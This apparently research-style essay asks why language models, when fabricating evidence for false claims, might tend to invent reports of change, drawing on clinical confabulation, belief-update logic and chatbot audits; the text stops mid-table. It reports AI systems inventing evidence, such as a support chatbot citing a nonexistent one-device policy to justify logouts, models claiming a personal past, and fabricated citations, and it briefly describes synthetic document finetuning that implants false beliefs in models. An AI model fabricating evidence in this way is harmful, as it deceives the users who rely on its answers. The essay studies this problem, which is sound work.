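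Two invented pieces of evidence that evening parking is free in Marlow Bay illustrate the difference between telling a story and reporting a change. "Every evening a warden strolls along the seafront, chats to the drivers and never writes a ticket" has a character, a setting and a series of actions, but it describes a standing practice. "Charging hours: 8 am to 6 pm (previously 8 pm)" reports a change but is hardly a story.

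Supports with higher narrativity may still report changes more often on average. Suppose the most story-like supports did so 40 percentage points more often than the least story-like, with an even rise in between. A difference of 0.1 in mean narrativity, as in FaithDial and BEGIN, would then add four points to the share of changes, and HaluEval's difference of 0.017 would add less than one. A study would need about 1,700 supports in each group to detect a rise from a base rate of 20% to 24%. So even if the finding holds for current models, it could explain only a modest excess of invented changes unless the link between stories and changes is very strong.

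### Looking for the effect in later models

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a 2026 survey, still cites the 2024 result and suggests that if errors are more narrative than correct outputs, the way models learn must reinforce narrative structure. That does not follow, because imitation would produce the same difference if the general writing that a model falls back on includes stories.

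*Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by mostly the same team, tests whether models can supply a missing event in a person's life. It uses mostly unpublished texts on Black history to build timelines for 156 little-known people, typically with six events each, then hides one event and asks models to fill it in. GPT-5-chat did best: its event was close enough in meaning to the real one up to 59.7% of the time. Models did better on biographical events than on intellectual history, and better when the prompt named the type of event. Current models can therefore fill a gap with a plausible event. But the task requires an event, so the results don't show how often a model would choose one over a standing claim.

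Liu and colleagues come closest to testing the mechanism. They studied two small models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using features, which are patterns of internal activity that a separate program extracts. They selected the features that were more active in more story-like texts, 2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama. They then compared the effect of switching these off with that of switching off the same number of randomly chosen features.

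The features matter for storytelling. Removing them lowered the agency score of Gemma's output by 1.86 points on the five-point scale, while removing random features lowered it by 0.36. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories, each with one story written without these features and one written without random features. They didn't know which was which, and in 78 pairs the majority found the story written without random features more narrative.

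If models also use this machinery to fill gaps, then switching it off should make false replies less probable relative to true ones. Liu and colleagues checked this on three benchmarks, including two of the collections from the 2024 study. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing random features:

| Benchmark | What the model chooses between | Gemma | Llama |
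|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | True answers and common misconceptions | +2.8 (±2.2) | +2.5 (±2.2) |
| FaithDial | Replies with and without support in the source | −2.0 (±1.2) | −0.7 (±1.1) |
| BEGIN | Replies with and without support in the source | +0.5 (±1.6) | +0.5 (±1.4) |

Only the TruthfulQA results match the theory's prediction, and the model has probably read these popular misconceptions many times, so choosing one is not filling a gap. On FaithDial, Gemma did worse without its narrative features. The models only rated ready-made replies, so the test doesn't show what they would have written themselves. A better test would be to ask the models to support a false claim, with the narrative features on and off, and count the reports of change in each condition.

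Switching off the features tied to agency in these models disrupted the order of events in their stories more than switching off the features tied to events. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama without its agency features explained how to repair one instead. If these models' stories are mainly about somebody doing something, a tendency to tell stories might lead them to produce personal anecdotes more readily than amendments to parking rules.

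Models do invent anecdotes of that kind. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) reports that a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, invented a past for itself in about 40% of its turns when users described an experience and asked it to respond in kind. The examples, which include growing up around the elderly and volunteering on a crisis line, are roles and circumstances offered to show sympathy. The rate was close to zero on material that did not invite such disclosures.

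### The clinical comparison

Doctors have long recorded what patients with memory disorders invent. In 1987 the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman compared patients with Alzheimer's disease and patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, severe memory loss caused by thiamine deficiency, often after years of heavy drinking. He distinguished two types of confabulation. Provoked confabulations are wrong answers to direct questions or memory tests and resemble the mistakes healthy people make when a memory has faded. Spontaneous confabulations are unprompted and tend to be more elaborate.

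*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) turns this typology into measurements for language models. It uses three:

- The spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens stands in for confidence of delivery.
- An elaboration ratio stands in for the narrative built around an answer.
- The gap between stated and actual confidence stands in for failed self-monitoring.

The study applied them to 200 answers that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gave to trivia questions. With reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but it confabulated on 66% (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). The automatic labels agreed well with 50 labels that people assigned by hand (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement).

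The clinical distinction is based on timing, so all of these answers count as provoked because they responded to a question. "Spontaneous" here means confident and elaborate. An elaborate answer is not necessarily a narrative, because a model can surround a wrong answer with several sentences of false claims about how things are, without describing any event. The study shows that a setting can turn a model that declines to answer into one that invents, but it does not record whether the inventions describe events.

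The idea that confabulation fills gaps in memory is disputed in medicine. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996) asked 16 patients with amnesia about things that do not exist, which nobody could remember. Those who confabulated were no more likely than the rest to make up an answer. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) studied 29 patients and asked 25 of them questions such as "Who is princess Lolita?" Only 5 invented anything. Patients who did so also tended to give more false answers to ordinary questions (a correlation of 0.69), so gap-filling may explain some confabulations in conversation. But gap-filling did not distinguish the patients who acted on their false beliefs. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder study the equivalent behaviour in language models, the fabrication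 of facts about unfamiliar entities, and show that adjusting certain internal directions alters it.

### Routine or change?

Patients' inventions mostly concern routine. *Confabulation in Alzheimer's disease and amnesia* (La Corte, Serra and colleagues, 2010) classified 424 confabulations from 18 patients. In 42% of those from Alzheimer's patients, and 62% of those from patients with other forms of amnesia, the patient had mistaken a habit, a repeated event or a well-learned fact for a particular episode. Fantastic inventions are rare, and made up under 5% of confabulations in the studies reviewed in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015). One of its examples is a 67-year-old woman who, when asked how her illness began, described a sore throat that kept her home from school.

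The patients who acted on their confabulations show the same pattern. Of the nine whose false beliefs Nahum and colleagues describe, five tried to leave the hospital to go to work, and others expected dinner guests or a flight. Only one clearly believed in a change that had not happened. He wanted to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who were visiting him regularly.

If models resembled these patients, their most common invention would be an old or typical state presented as the current one. For example, a model would generate the claim that Marlow Bay's meters run until 6 pm because meters in many towns do. Healthy people who invent rules on purpose can produce the same kind of claim. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* asked people to answer questions whose answers they did not know. Its example answer, about an American retirement account, describes a flat 15%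 tax on withdrawals and compulsory payments from the age of 65, both as standing rules.

However, the comparison is weakened by a difference in where routines come from: a patient's come from one life, and a model's from its training corpus. If that corpus includes a great deal of news, "the council has changed the hours" may be a familiar routine for the model. The clinical pattern and the imitation view then both predict that models fall back on what is familiar, and the form of the invention depends on the training text.

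Some clinical cases contain an invented change, and in two of them the patient used it to explain something. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a man of 61, admitted in the early 2000s, who thought that the year was 1976 and that Jimmy Carter was president. Those beliefs were outdated, but he also explained his brother's supposed absence by saying, wrongly, that his brother had emigrated. His brother was in fact visiting him every week.

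*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. Asked how he could already have four children, he replied, falsely, that they were adopted. The invented adoption let him keep his false claim while accepting that he had four children. The paper calls the first error primary confabulation and the second, made in defence of the first, secondary confabulation. Henry's position resembles that of a chatbot whose user has just asked how it can be sure, although two cases chosen as illustrations cannot establish a rate.

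## The view that a change makes a false claim fit the known facts

Henry's invented adoption made his false claim fit a fact he accepted, and an invented change could do the same for a language model. If a model has learned that one person chairs a board but has to support the claim that someone else does, it can write that the second person replaced the first. The claim then no longer contradicts the learned fact, because the two apply to different times.

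Nobody appears to have published this argument about the evidence that models invent. Logicians have studied how beliefs should change when the world does, psychologists have studied how people explain contradictions, and computer scientists have tested how models handle outdated facts. Applying their work to invented evidence is an inference.

### What each kind of support gives up

Suppose a model's training corpus ends in December and includes documents from Marlow Bay's harbour board. The model has learned that Helen Marsh became chair in 2021, that the November minutes list her as chair and that the board has one chair at a time. Nothing in the corpus suggests that she has been replaced, so the model also treats her as the current chair. A user then asks for evidence of the false claim that Tom Pell chairs the board.

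| What the model has learned | "Pell has been chair since 2020" | "Pell is the chair" | "Pell replaced Marsh in March" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh became chair in 2021 | Given up | Left open | Kept |
| Marsh was chair in November | Given up | Left open | Kept |
| The board has one chair at a time | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Marsh is still the chair | Given up | Given up | Given up |

None of the three supports is compatible with Marsh still being the chair, because the false claim itself rules that out. They differ on the earlier facts. "Pell is the chair" is compatible with those facts, but it leaves open whether the chair has changed or the records were wrong. Only the report of change includes an explicit statement that Marsh was the chair until somebody replaced her.

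The date of an invented change must also fit the known facts. "Pell replaced Marsh last October" would contradict the November minutes. If models invent changes to fit what they have learned, they should usually date them after their latest evidence, a period they also have no way to check.

The argument can also be put in terms of odds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the board has changed its chair since November and a 0.1% chance that the records naming Marsh were wrong. Suppose also that Pell is equally likely to be the chair in either case. Then, if Pell really is the chair:

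odds of a change against an error = 10% ÷ 0.1% = 100 to 1

A birthplace cannot change, so if somebody's birthplace differs from the one on record, the record must be wrong.

These odds describe what a careful reasoner would conclude if the false claim were true. A language model's probabilities might follow the same pattern, because documents that link two people to one post often explain that one succeeded the other. To that extent the argument relies on imitation. But it also predicts that the form of an invention depends on whether the model has learned a particular fact that contradicts the claim, as well as on the genre it is imitating.

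A model can also avoid the conflict. For example, it could write "Pell signed the board's latest accounts", which supports the false claim without mentioning Marsh or any change. Reconciling the claim with the known facts is therefore one of several options, and the argument alone does not show how often a model would take it.

### Revising a belief and updating it

Logicians distinguish two ways of accepting information that conflicts with a belief. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, call them revision and update. Revision applies when the world has stayed the same, so the old belief was wrong. Update applies when the world has changed, so the old belief may have been right before the change. The standard rules for rational belief change, published by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1985, suit revision. Katsuno and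 Mendelzon argued that update needs drastically different rules.

*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) works through their example of a room with a table, a book and a magazine. An observer can see through the door that either the book or the magazine is on the table, not both, but the light is too poor to tell which. The observer then learns that the book is on the floor.

If this comes from somebody who took a closer look, the magazine must be on the table, and drawing that conclusion is called revision. But suppose a robot has just obeyed an order to put the book on the floor. If the book was on the table, the robot has moved it and the table is now empty. If the magazine was on the table, the robot has done nothing. The observer should therefore conclude only that the book is on the floor and that the magazine may or may not be on the table, which is called update. Using revision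 here would imply that moving the book puts the magazine on the table.

In symbols, K stands for the beliefs, φ for the new information, and square brackets for the set of possible situations in which something is true:

revision: [K ∗ φ] = min([φ], ≤K)

update: [K ⋄ φ] = ⋃ min([φ], ≤w), for every situation w in [K]

Revision ranks all situations once, by how plausible they are given the beliefs as a whole, and keeps the most plausible of those in which φ is true. Update takes each situation the observer thought possible, finds what it would most plausibly have turned into, and pools the results. Aravanis shows that Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules allow the sensible answer about the magazine but do not guarantee it, since some methods that obey every rule still conclude that the magazine is on the table.

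Someone who believes that Marsh chairs the board and then hears that Pell does can likewise revise, concluding that the belief about Marsh was mistaken, or update, concluding that her term has ended. A report that something has changed indicates that the listener should update rather than revise.

Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* comes closest to the argument about invented changes. It treats update as a search for an explanation, in which an agent that learns a new fact looks for the most plausible event that could have caused it, then works out what else that event would have changed. In one example, a database lists Fred's salary as $40,000 but does not settle whether he works in Purchasing or Finance. New information then puts his salary at $50,000. If he works in Purchasing, a raise of that size is more likely than a promotion, so his grade has probably stayed the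 same, but if he works in Finance, a promotion is more likely, so his grade has probably risen too.

Some observations can't be explained by a change. If litmus paper turns blue in a liquid that the agent believed to be an acid, no event in the agent's theory accounts for it, because acid turns litmus red. The agent has to revise its belief and conclude that the liquid was a base all along. Boutilier notes that a rule requiring an event to explain every observation would have to allow for miracles. If an event is possible but too far-fetched, revising the old belief is more sensible.

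Boutilier's agents start from an observation and look for its cause. A chatbot defending a falsehood has no observation to explain, and no researcher has shown that it searches in a similar way. Still, the condition in his formal account is relevant here, because a change can reconcile two conflicting claims only if some reasonably likely event leads from the old state to the new one.

### How people explain contradictions

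Since William James, many philosophers have held that a person who meets a contradiction should give up as few beliefs as possible. Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi (2004), in *Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency*, proposed that people also use what they know about causes to explain how the contradiction arose. In this account, people notice an inconsistency when they cannot imagine one situation in which all the statements are true, and they then withdraw a statement that seems doubtful or conflicts with an undeniable fact. In an example that *Motivated explanation* takes from this work, Paolo has gone to fetch the car and should be back in five minutes, but does not return. The people waiting withdraw an assumption and look for a reason for his absence.

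*Domino effects in causal contradictions* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2015) describes a 2011 test of this idea. Participants read that anyone bitten by a viper dies, and that somebody was bitten but did not die. They more often invented an explanation, such as an antidote or heavy clothing, than replied that viper bites are not always deadly or that there was no bite. When they were offered all four replies, they again preferred the invented explanations. However, heavy clothing is a circumstance, not a change, so people who prefer explanations do not necessarily prefer reports of change.

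When statements contradict each other about time, people invent things closer to the inventions at issue here. Kelly and Khemlani (2021), in *Temporal explanations help resolve temporal conflicts*, gave people short sets of statements. In one set, a blood drive was open from 9 am to 4 pm, Trisha arrived at 5 pm, and Trisha gave blood there. They asked, "What, if anything, follows?" In half the problems, the times were compatible.

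Kelly and Khemlani analysed answers from 45 participants, who gave an explanation involving time in 75% of the inconsistent problems and 4% of the consistent ones. A typical explanation was "The staff meeting was postponed", which is a report of change. Participants also flatly denied a statement in 67% of the inconsistent problems, and some answers did both.

In a second experiment, 50 people had to choose. In the scenario, Ruthie attended a concert that ran from 9 pm to 11 pm, although she arrived at 11:30 pm.

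| Reply | Inconsistent problems | Consistent problems |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation ("The concert was delayed by two hours") | 82% | 22% |
| A denial ("Ruthie did not attend the concert") | 10% | 5% |
| Nothing follows | 8% | 73% |

The comparison was slightly biased against the denials because they rejected Ruthie's attendance, which the problem had presented as a discovered fact, whereas the explanations adjusted the concert's hours. In a third experiment, both replies concerned the hours, and participants still often preferred the explanation.

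This is good evidence that people readily suppose a change of plan to make incompatible statements fit. It does not show that they do so to protect what they already believe, which is the motive the argument about models relies on. The 2015 experiments suggest otherwise. In one example, participants read that David put a book on a shelf, the shelf collapsed and a vase broke. They then read that David had not put the book there. The shelf could have collapsed for another reason, but when Khemlani and Johnson-Laird contradicted the first event in such a chain, participants accepted the later ones only 25% of the time, compared with 89% when the events were unrelated. People seem to want a coherent account of what happened, even if it means giving up more beliefs than logic requires. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) also notes that changes of belief based on explanations often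 depart from the formal rules.

An invented cause can also make a claim more convincing than it should be. "Marsh resigned and Pell took over" cannot be more probable than "Marsh resigned", because it also requires Pell to have taken over. Yet Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005) found that people evaluating explanations for inconsistencies rated a cause together with its effect as more probable than the cause alone. In the five studies in *Hidden conflicts*, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012) found that people had more trouble detecting an inconsistency after they had explained it.

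Models learn from text by people who explain things this way, so they may have learned to do the same. But the participants were making sense of contradictory statements that the experimenters had given them. A model that defends a false claim has to connect the claim with something it learned in training, which may not appear in the conversation.

### Whether models treat changeable facts differently

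If models invent changes to avoid conflicts with what they have learned, they should be sensitive to whether a fact can change. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (*When Facts Change*, 2026) tested this with 2,380 facts that had changed in 2025, such as which team an athlete played for, and a similar number of fixed facts, such as birthplaces. They gave models a question and a short passage containing either the true answer or a false one, and asked them to evaluate the passage critically before deciding whether to rely on it.

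A model that took proper account of whether a fact can change would accept a passage about the baseball player Juan Soto's new team, because players move, and reject one that gave him a new birthplace. Six reasoning models considered whether the fact could have changed in about 3% to 36% of their reasoning texts on changed facts, but in at most 1.3% of those on fixed facts. Their answers hardly reflected this difference. When shown a false passage about a fixed fact, they gave the false answer 58% to 94% of the time. When shown a true passage about a changed fact, they gave the new answer 52% to 83% of the time. Five of the six adopted the false answers about fixed facts more often than the true answers about changed ones.

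Wallat and colleagues then told the models to pay special attention to whether the answer could change over time. On changed facts, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, reasoned about change in 60% of its texts, up from 20%, and its share of correct answers rose from 64% to 75%. On fixed facts with false passages, that share stayed at 34%.

Even the difference in reasoning may have a simpler cause. The researchers gave the date of the change to the model that wrote the false passages about changed facts, and a date in a passage could prompt thoughts of change. Contrary to what the argument would suggest, stating that a passage came from 2025, after most of the models' cutoffs, lowered the share of such reasoning from 28% to 20% in GPT-OSS-120B and from 21% to 11% in the smaller Qwen-3-8B.

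The argument also assumes that the model notices a conflict. In a sample of 1,000 questions about changed facts with true passages, GPT-OSS-120B noted a conflict with its memory in 20% of cases and Qwen-3-8B in 10%. Sometimes neither model will have learned the old answer, so there was no conflict to note. The larger model noted conflicts more often, and the strongest current models may do so more often still. A model might also produce a reconciling sentence without stating the conflict, because written reasoning doesn't fully show how a model reaches its output.

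Earlier researchers disagreed about whether changeable facts are easier to overwrite. The team behind the DYNAMICQA dataset found that passages contradicting a model's memory were less persuasive for changeable facts. The team behind MULAN found that models gave up changeable facts more readily. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, reproduced both results, then tried each team's method on the other's facts. These are the rates at which one model, Llama 2 Chat, switched to the new answer:

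| Source of the facts | Method | Fixed facts | Changeable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAMICQA | DYNAMICQA | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| DYNAMICQA | MULAN | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| MULAN | DYNAMICQA | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| MULAN | MULAN | 38.7% | 52.4% |

For this model, the direction of the result depends on which facts are tested, not on the method. MULAN's facts are probably the better guide. MULAN classified a fact as changeable if facts of that kind take different values over time, such as who holds an office. DYNAMICQA used the number of edits on Wikipedia, but an edit may only have corrected a mistake or swapped a synonym. More than half of its supposedly changeable facts had an edit count of two, one more than the fixed facts, and some were about things that don't change, such as a film's director.

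However, MULAN's result does not hold for every model. When Dey and colleagues applied its method to three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, only the middle one gave up changeable facts more often than unchangeable ones (47% against 38%). The rates differed by less than one percentage point in the smallest and largest models. Dey and colleagues conclude that the question remains open.

All of these experiments measure what models accept, not what they invent, and none compares a standing claim ("Pell is the chair") with a report of change ("Pell replaced Marsh in March"). MULAN prompts the model to imagine that a different answer is true, without mentioning a change. A closer test would present the same false answer in both forms and count how often the model adopts it in each. A higher rate for the report of change would show that such reports help models reconcile a false claim they read with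 what they already know, but not that models invent them for that reason.

It can also be hard to tell what a model knows about a changing fact. In another paper called *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models about cloud computing services and disease outbreaks whose details had changed before the models' cutoffs. In 32% to 45% of cases, a model gave an outdated answer to an open question but picked the current one from a list. Such a model has learned both the old state and the new one, and the way the user asks may affect which of them a claim must fit.

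### Evidence from implanted facts

In synthetic document finetuning, researchers deliberately train a model to treat a false claim as true. They have another model write many documents that present the claim as fact, then train the first model on them. In 2025 a team at Anthropic reported that the method worked for all but the most implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues found in the same year that it implanted claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

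Both results concern plausibility in general. A false event may be plausible because it could have happened after the cutoff, or because it concerns something obscure. The argument about known facts would be stronger if the same false event were easier to implant when the documents dated it after the model's cutoff rather than before. Like the two results, this would be evidence about whether models accept false claims.

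### Where invented changes should cluster

The argument makes a prediction that the imitation and story views do not. Reports of change should be most common where the model has learned a contrary fact that could since have changed:

| False claim to support | What the model has learned | Reports of change |
|---|---|---|
| Pell chairs the harbour board | Marsh chairs it | Common |
| Marsh was born in Hull | She was born in Leeds | Rare |
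| Pell chairs the harbour board | Nothing about who chairs it | No more common than usual |

If models only imitate news, they should invent changes whenever the subject and wording resemble news, whether or not they know who the chair is. If they fill gaps with stories, they should invent changes most often where they know least. The important comparison is therefore between the first and last rows. The second row is a weaker test because any explanation would predict few invented changes of birthplace.

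Researchers could test this view by implanting a fact in a model. They would train one copy of the model on documents that name Marsh as the chair of a fictional board, and another copy on the same documents with her name removed, then ask both for evidence that Pell is the chair. If the first copy invented more changes of chair, the cause would have to be what it had learned about Marsh. Comparing a famous board with an obscure one would not settle the matter, because news covers famous boards more. Coders should also check whether Pell takes over from Marsh after the date of the latest document, since only such a change reconciles the claim with the documents.

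When a fact is fixed, a model can still invent a change in the record of it. It cannot sensibly claim that Marsh's birthplace has moved, but it can claim that the council corrected her official biography last year. Such a correction makes the false claim fit the older documents as well as a change in the fact would. People seldom gave this kind of explanation in Kelly and Khemlani's first experiment, where they blamed wrong information, such as inaccurate opening hours, in fewer than 2% of their answers. Coders should still count such corrections separately.

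How much this mechanism could contribute to an overall excess of invented changes depends on how often models defend claims that conflict with something they have learned. Ravichander and colleagues found that when models named the wrong college for a senator, the right one was usually in the training text, so such conflicts may be common. But a model may not have retained a fact that was in its training text. True supports will also often report changes where the world has changed since the training cutoff. The mechanism would therefore produce an excess among fabricated supports only if the claims they back conflicted with something the model had learned more often than the claims backed by true supports do.

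## The view that there is no general tendency, and what audits of chatbots show

The imitation, story and reconciliation views are all explanations of a tendency that nobody has measured, and a sceptic can reply that it may not exist. A writer can describe almost any event as a change, so anyone using a loose definition would find changes everywhere. People notice invented rules because they act on them, so the well-known cases may not be typical. Much fabricated evidence also consists of citations, court cases and quotations that report no change.

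### A definition that almost everything satisfies

Philosophers have met this problem too. In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), Bertrand Russell held, roughly, that a thing changes when a statement about it is true at one time and false at another. This definition covers far more than people usually mean by change. When a girl outgrows her father, "He is taller than his daughter" stops being true, so by Russell's definition the father has changed, even though his height is the same. Peter Geach later called such cases "mere Cambridge changes", after the university where Russell had worked.

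The sentence "The council discussed parking in March" reports a change by Russell's standard, because the council had not yet held that discussion in February. The same is true of a sentence about any other event, so a count on this basis would only measure how often supports mention events. It would show a tendency that did not exist if fabricated supports contained more events than true ones but no more new rules or new officials. It could also hide a real tendency if true supports contained more events of other kinds.

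The coding rule proposed earlier excludes the council's discussion, but it still includes many statements that nobody would call news. "Marsh has been chair since 2021" implies that she was not the chair in 2020, and "The harbour board was founded in 1921" implies that there was no board in 1920. Chatbots often produce such statements. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, a Finnish broadcaster asked ChatGPT who the pope was. ChatGPT named Francis and added, correctly, that he had been elected in March 2013, which was a change from twelve years earlier.

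Two refinements would deal with most of these cases. Coders could record the date of each change and count recent ones separately, for example those from the two years before the answer. They could also count changes that a sentence only implies, through a word such as "since", with other suggestions of change. The sceptic is right that the result depends on the definition, so researchers should settle it before they see any data.

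### Why some invented rules became famous

In April 2025, programmers who used Cursor, an AI code editor, were logged out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to the company's support address and received an answer from a chatbot, signed "Sam". According to the answer, Cursor was designed to work with one device per subscription as a security feature. Other users complained online, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. One of the company's founders then wrote that no such policy existed.

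The one-device limit is fabricated support because the chatbot used it to justify its claim that the logouts were intended. But the sentence that users quoted states a standing rule about how the product works. The news site Ars Technica nevertheless reported that the chatbot had attributed the logouts to a new policy. People easily mistake a surprising rule for a new one, so readers and journalists may remember a change that was not in the chatbot's wording. The founder explained that the company had in fact recently changed the security of login sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the trouble. A correct answer might therefore have reported a change.

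In an older case of the same form, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot in November 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. Its answer indicated that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

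The refund rule is also a standing claim, since it doesn't suggest that the airline had ever had a different policy. It is an ordinary false answer rather than fabricated support, because the chatbot gave it as the answer to Moffatt's question and not as a reason to believe that answer. The case may not even be evidence about language models, since the conversation took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had given no information about the nature of its chatbot.

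Both inventions were policies, which makes them sound like examples of the tendency, but neither was a report of change. Both became known because somebody relied on the rule or objected to it. An invented statistic in a homework essay seldom costs anyone money, so it seldom reaches a newspaper or a tribunal. If people are also more likely to notice invented changes than other inventions, then collections of known cases will contain too many of them:

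P(change | noticed) = P(noticed | change) × P(change) ÷ P(noticed)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces of fabricated evidence report a change, and people notice 10% of these but only 2% of the other 900. The known cases will then be 10 reports of change and 18 other fabrications, so reports of change will make up 36% of known cases but only 10% of all fabrications. The real rates are unknown, and people could instead notice reports of change less often than other fabrications, in which case known cases would contain too few of them. Collecting more anecdotes would not help, because they too would include only the fabrications people noticed.

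### Citations and court cases

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two recent studies of fabricated references, a common form of fabricated evidence. Each study covered about 2.5 million papers. Topaz and colleagues, in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 by early 2026. Zhao and colleagues, who examined four collections of papers, estimated that about 147,000 fabricated references appeared in 2025. The totals differ widely, but both studies found a steep rise as chatbots came into wide use.

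Researchers who work on language models have the same problem in their own papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all papers from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that did not exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers on computing education, were invented. Its criteria were deliberately strict, so it reports 30 as a minimum.

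Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a similar record for the courts. His public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court dealt with material that AI had made up. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that it held more than 2,000 decisions from around the world by November 2026, most of them involving people without a lawyer. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases in the United Kingdom by October 2026. According to Langham (2026), most entries in Charlotin's database concern invented court cases. In the best-known one, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief written with ChatGPT's help. Charlotin records ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented cases and one false quotation in it.

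These numbers show that invented citations are common, but they do not show that invented changes are rare. A citation can carry a report of change. A lawyer might cite an invented case as evidence that an appeal court had overturned an earlier rule, and the published counts record only that the case does not exist. Invented citations are also easy to notice, because a judge or an editor can look up a case or an article in an index within minutes, so they are probably overrepresented among known fabrications.

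Because the hypothesis compares fabricated supports with true ones, a large number of citations could still make it false overall. Suppose that citations make up 80% of fabricated supports and 30% of true ones, and that 2% of citations in either group report a change. Suppose also that, among all other supports, 30% of the fabricated ones and 20% of the true ones do so. Then the overall rates are:

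fabricated: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

true: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%

In this example the general hypothesis is false, because the model's true supports include news of change about twice as often as its invented ones. But when the model invents something other than a citation, it is more likely to report a change than when it tells the truth. A study should therefore give results for each form of support as well as the overall rate. If only the narrower tendency exists, it would matter much more to someone asking a chatbot about parking rules than to someone asking for a reading list.

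### The EBU and BBC audit

News questions are a more promising place to look for invented changes than bibliographies. The largest published audit by news organisations is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), a joint project of the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They all asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", which came from audience searches. Some added questions about national issues.

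271 journalists rated more than 3,000 answers. They classed a problem as significant if it materially affected the answer, such as an error that could mislead the reader. Of the 2,709 answers to core questions, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31%, accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%.

The 20% combines fabricated facts with outdated ones, misread sources and altered quotations, so it is not a rate of invention. The published tables separate only the quotations from the rest. Across the four assistants, 464 answers (17%) contained significant factual errors apart from any problem with quotations. In 288 of these, the journalists found that the assistant had cited their own organisation's coverage and reproduced it inaccurately, so many of the errors were distortions of a real article. The EBU report describes outdated information as one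 of the most common accuracy problems but gives no figure for it.

The audit also supports the sceptic's point about other forms of fabricated evidence. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Some appear to have been entirely invented, including one attributed to Birmingham City Council about a strike by refuse workers. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced links to pages that did not exist. In 54% of Gemini's answers, the journalists found incorrect or unverifiable claims about sources, typically a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster. No other assistant exceeded 4%. Such attributions make a claim seem more authoritative but don't report any event. The prompts may have encouraged them, because every question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's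 material where possible.

The assistants in the study are now old, and they were already improving at the time. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the previous round to 37%. The EBU does not appear to have published a follow-up in 2026, and a July news report, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gave the 2025 figures.

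Other organisations have audited newer systems, but they have not separated inventions from outdated facts either. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reports in *Introducing NewsBench* on 12,542 answers from four chatbots, collected before the American midterm elections of 2026. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, with rates ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. The company used AI judges to rate the answers, after adjusting the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 27 of 1,497 errors (1.8%) in a category for confused or outdated timeframes. They consider this an undercount because many errors about time were placed in other categories.

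### Coding the published examples

The EBU and the BBC also published a guide to the kinds of error they had found, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (EBU, 2025). It lists fabricated facts and out-of-date information as separate types, with one or two examples of each. It does not count them, and one answer can belong to several types. Its examples and those in the main report are still useful for trying out the distinction between reports of change and standing claims:

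| Content of the answer | What was wrong | Coding |
|---|---|---|
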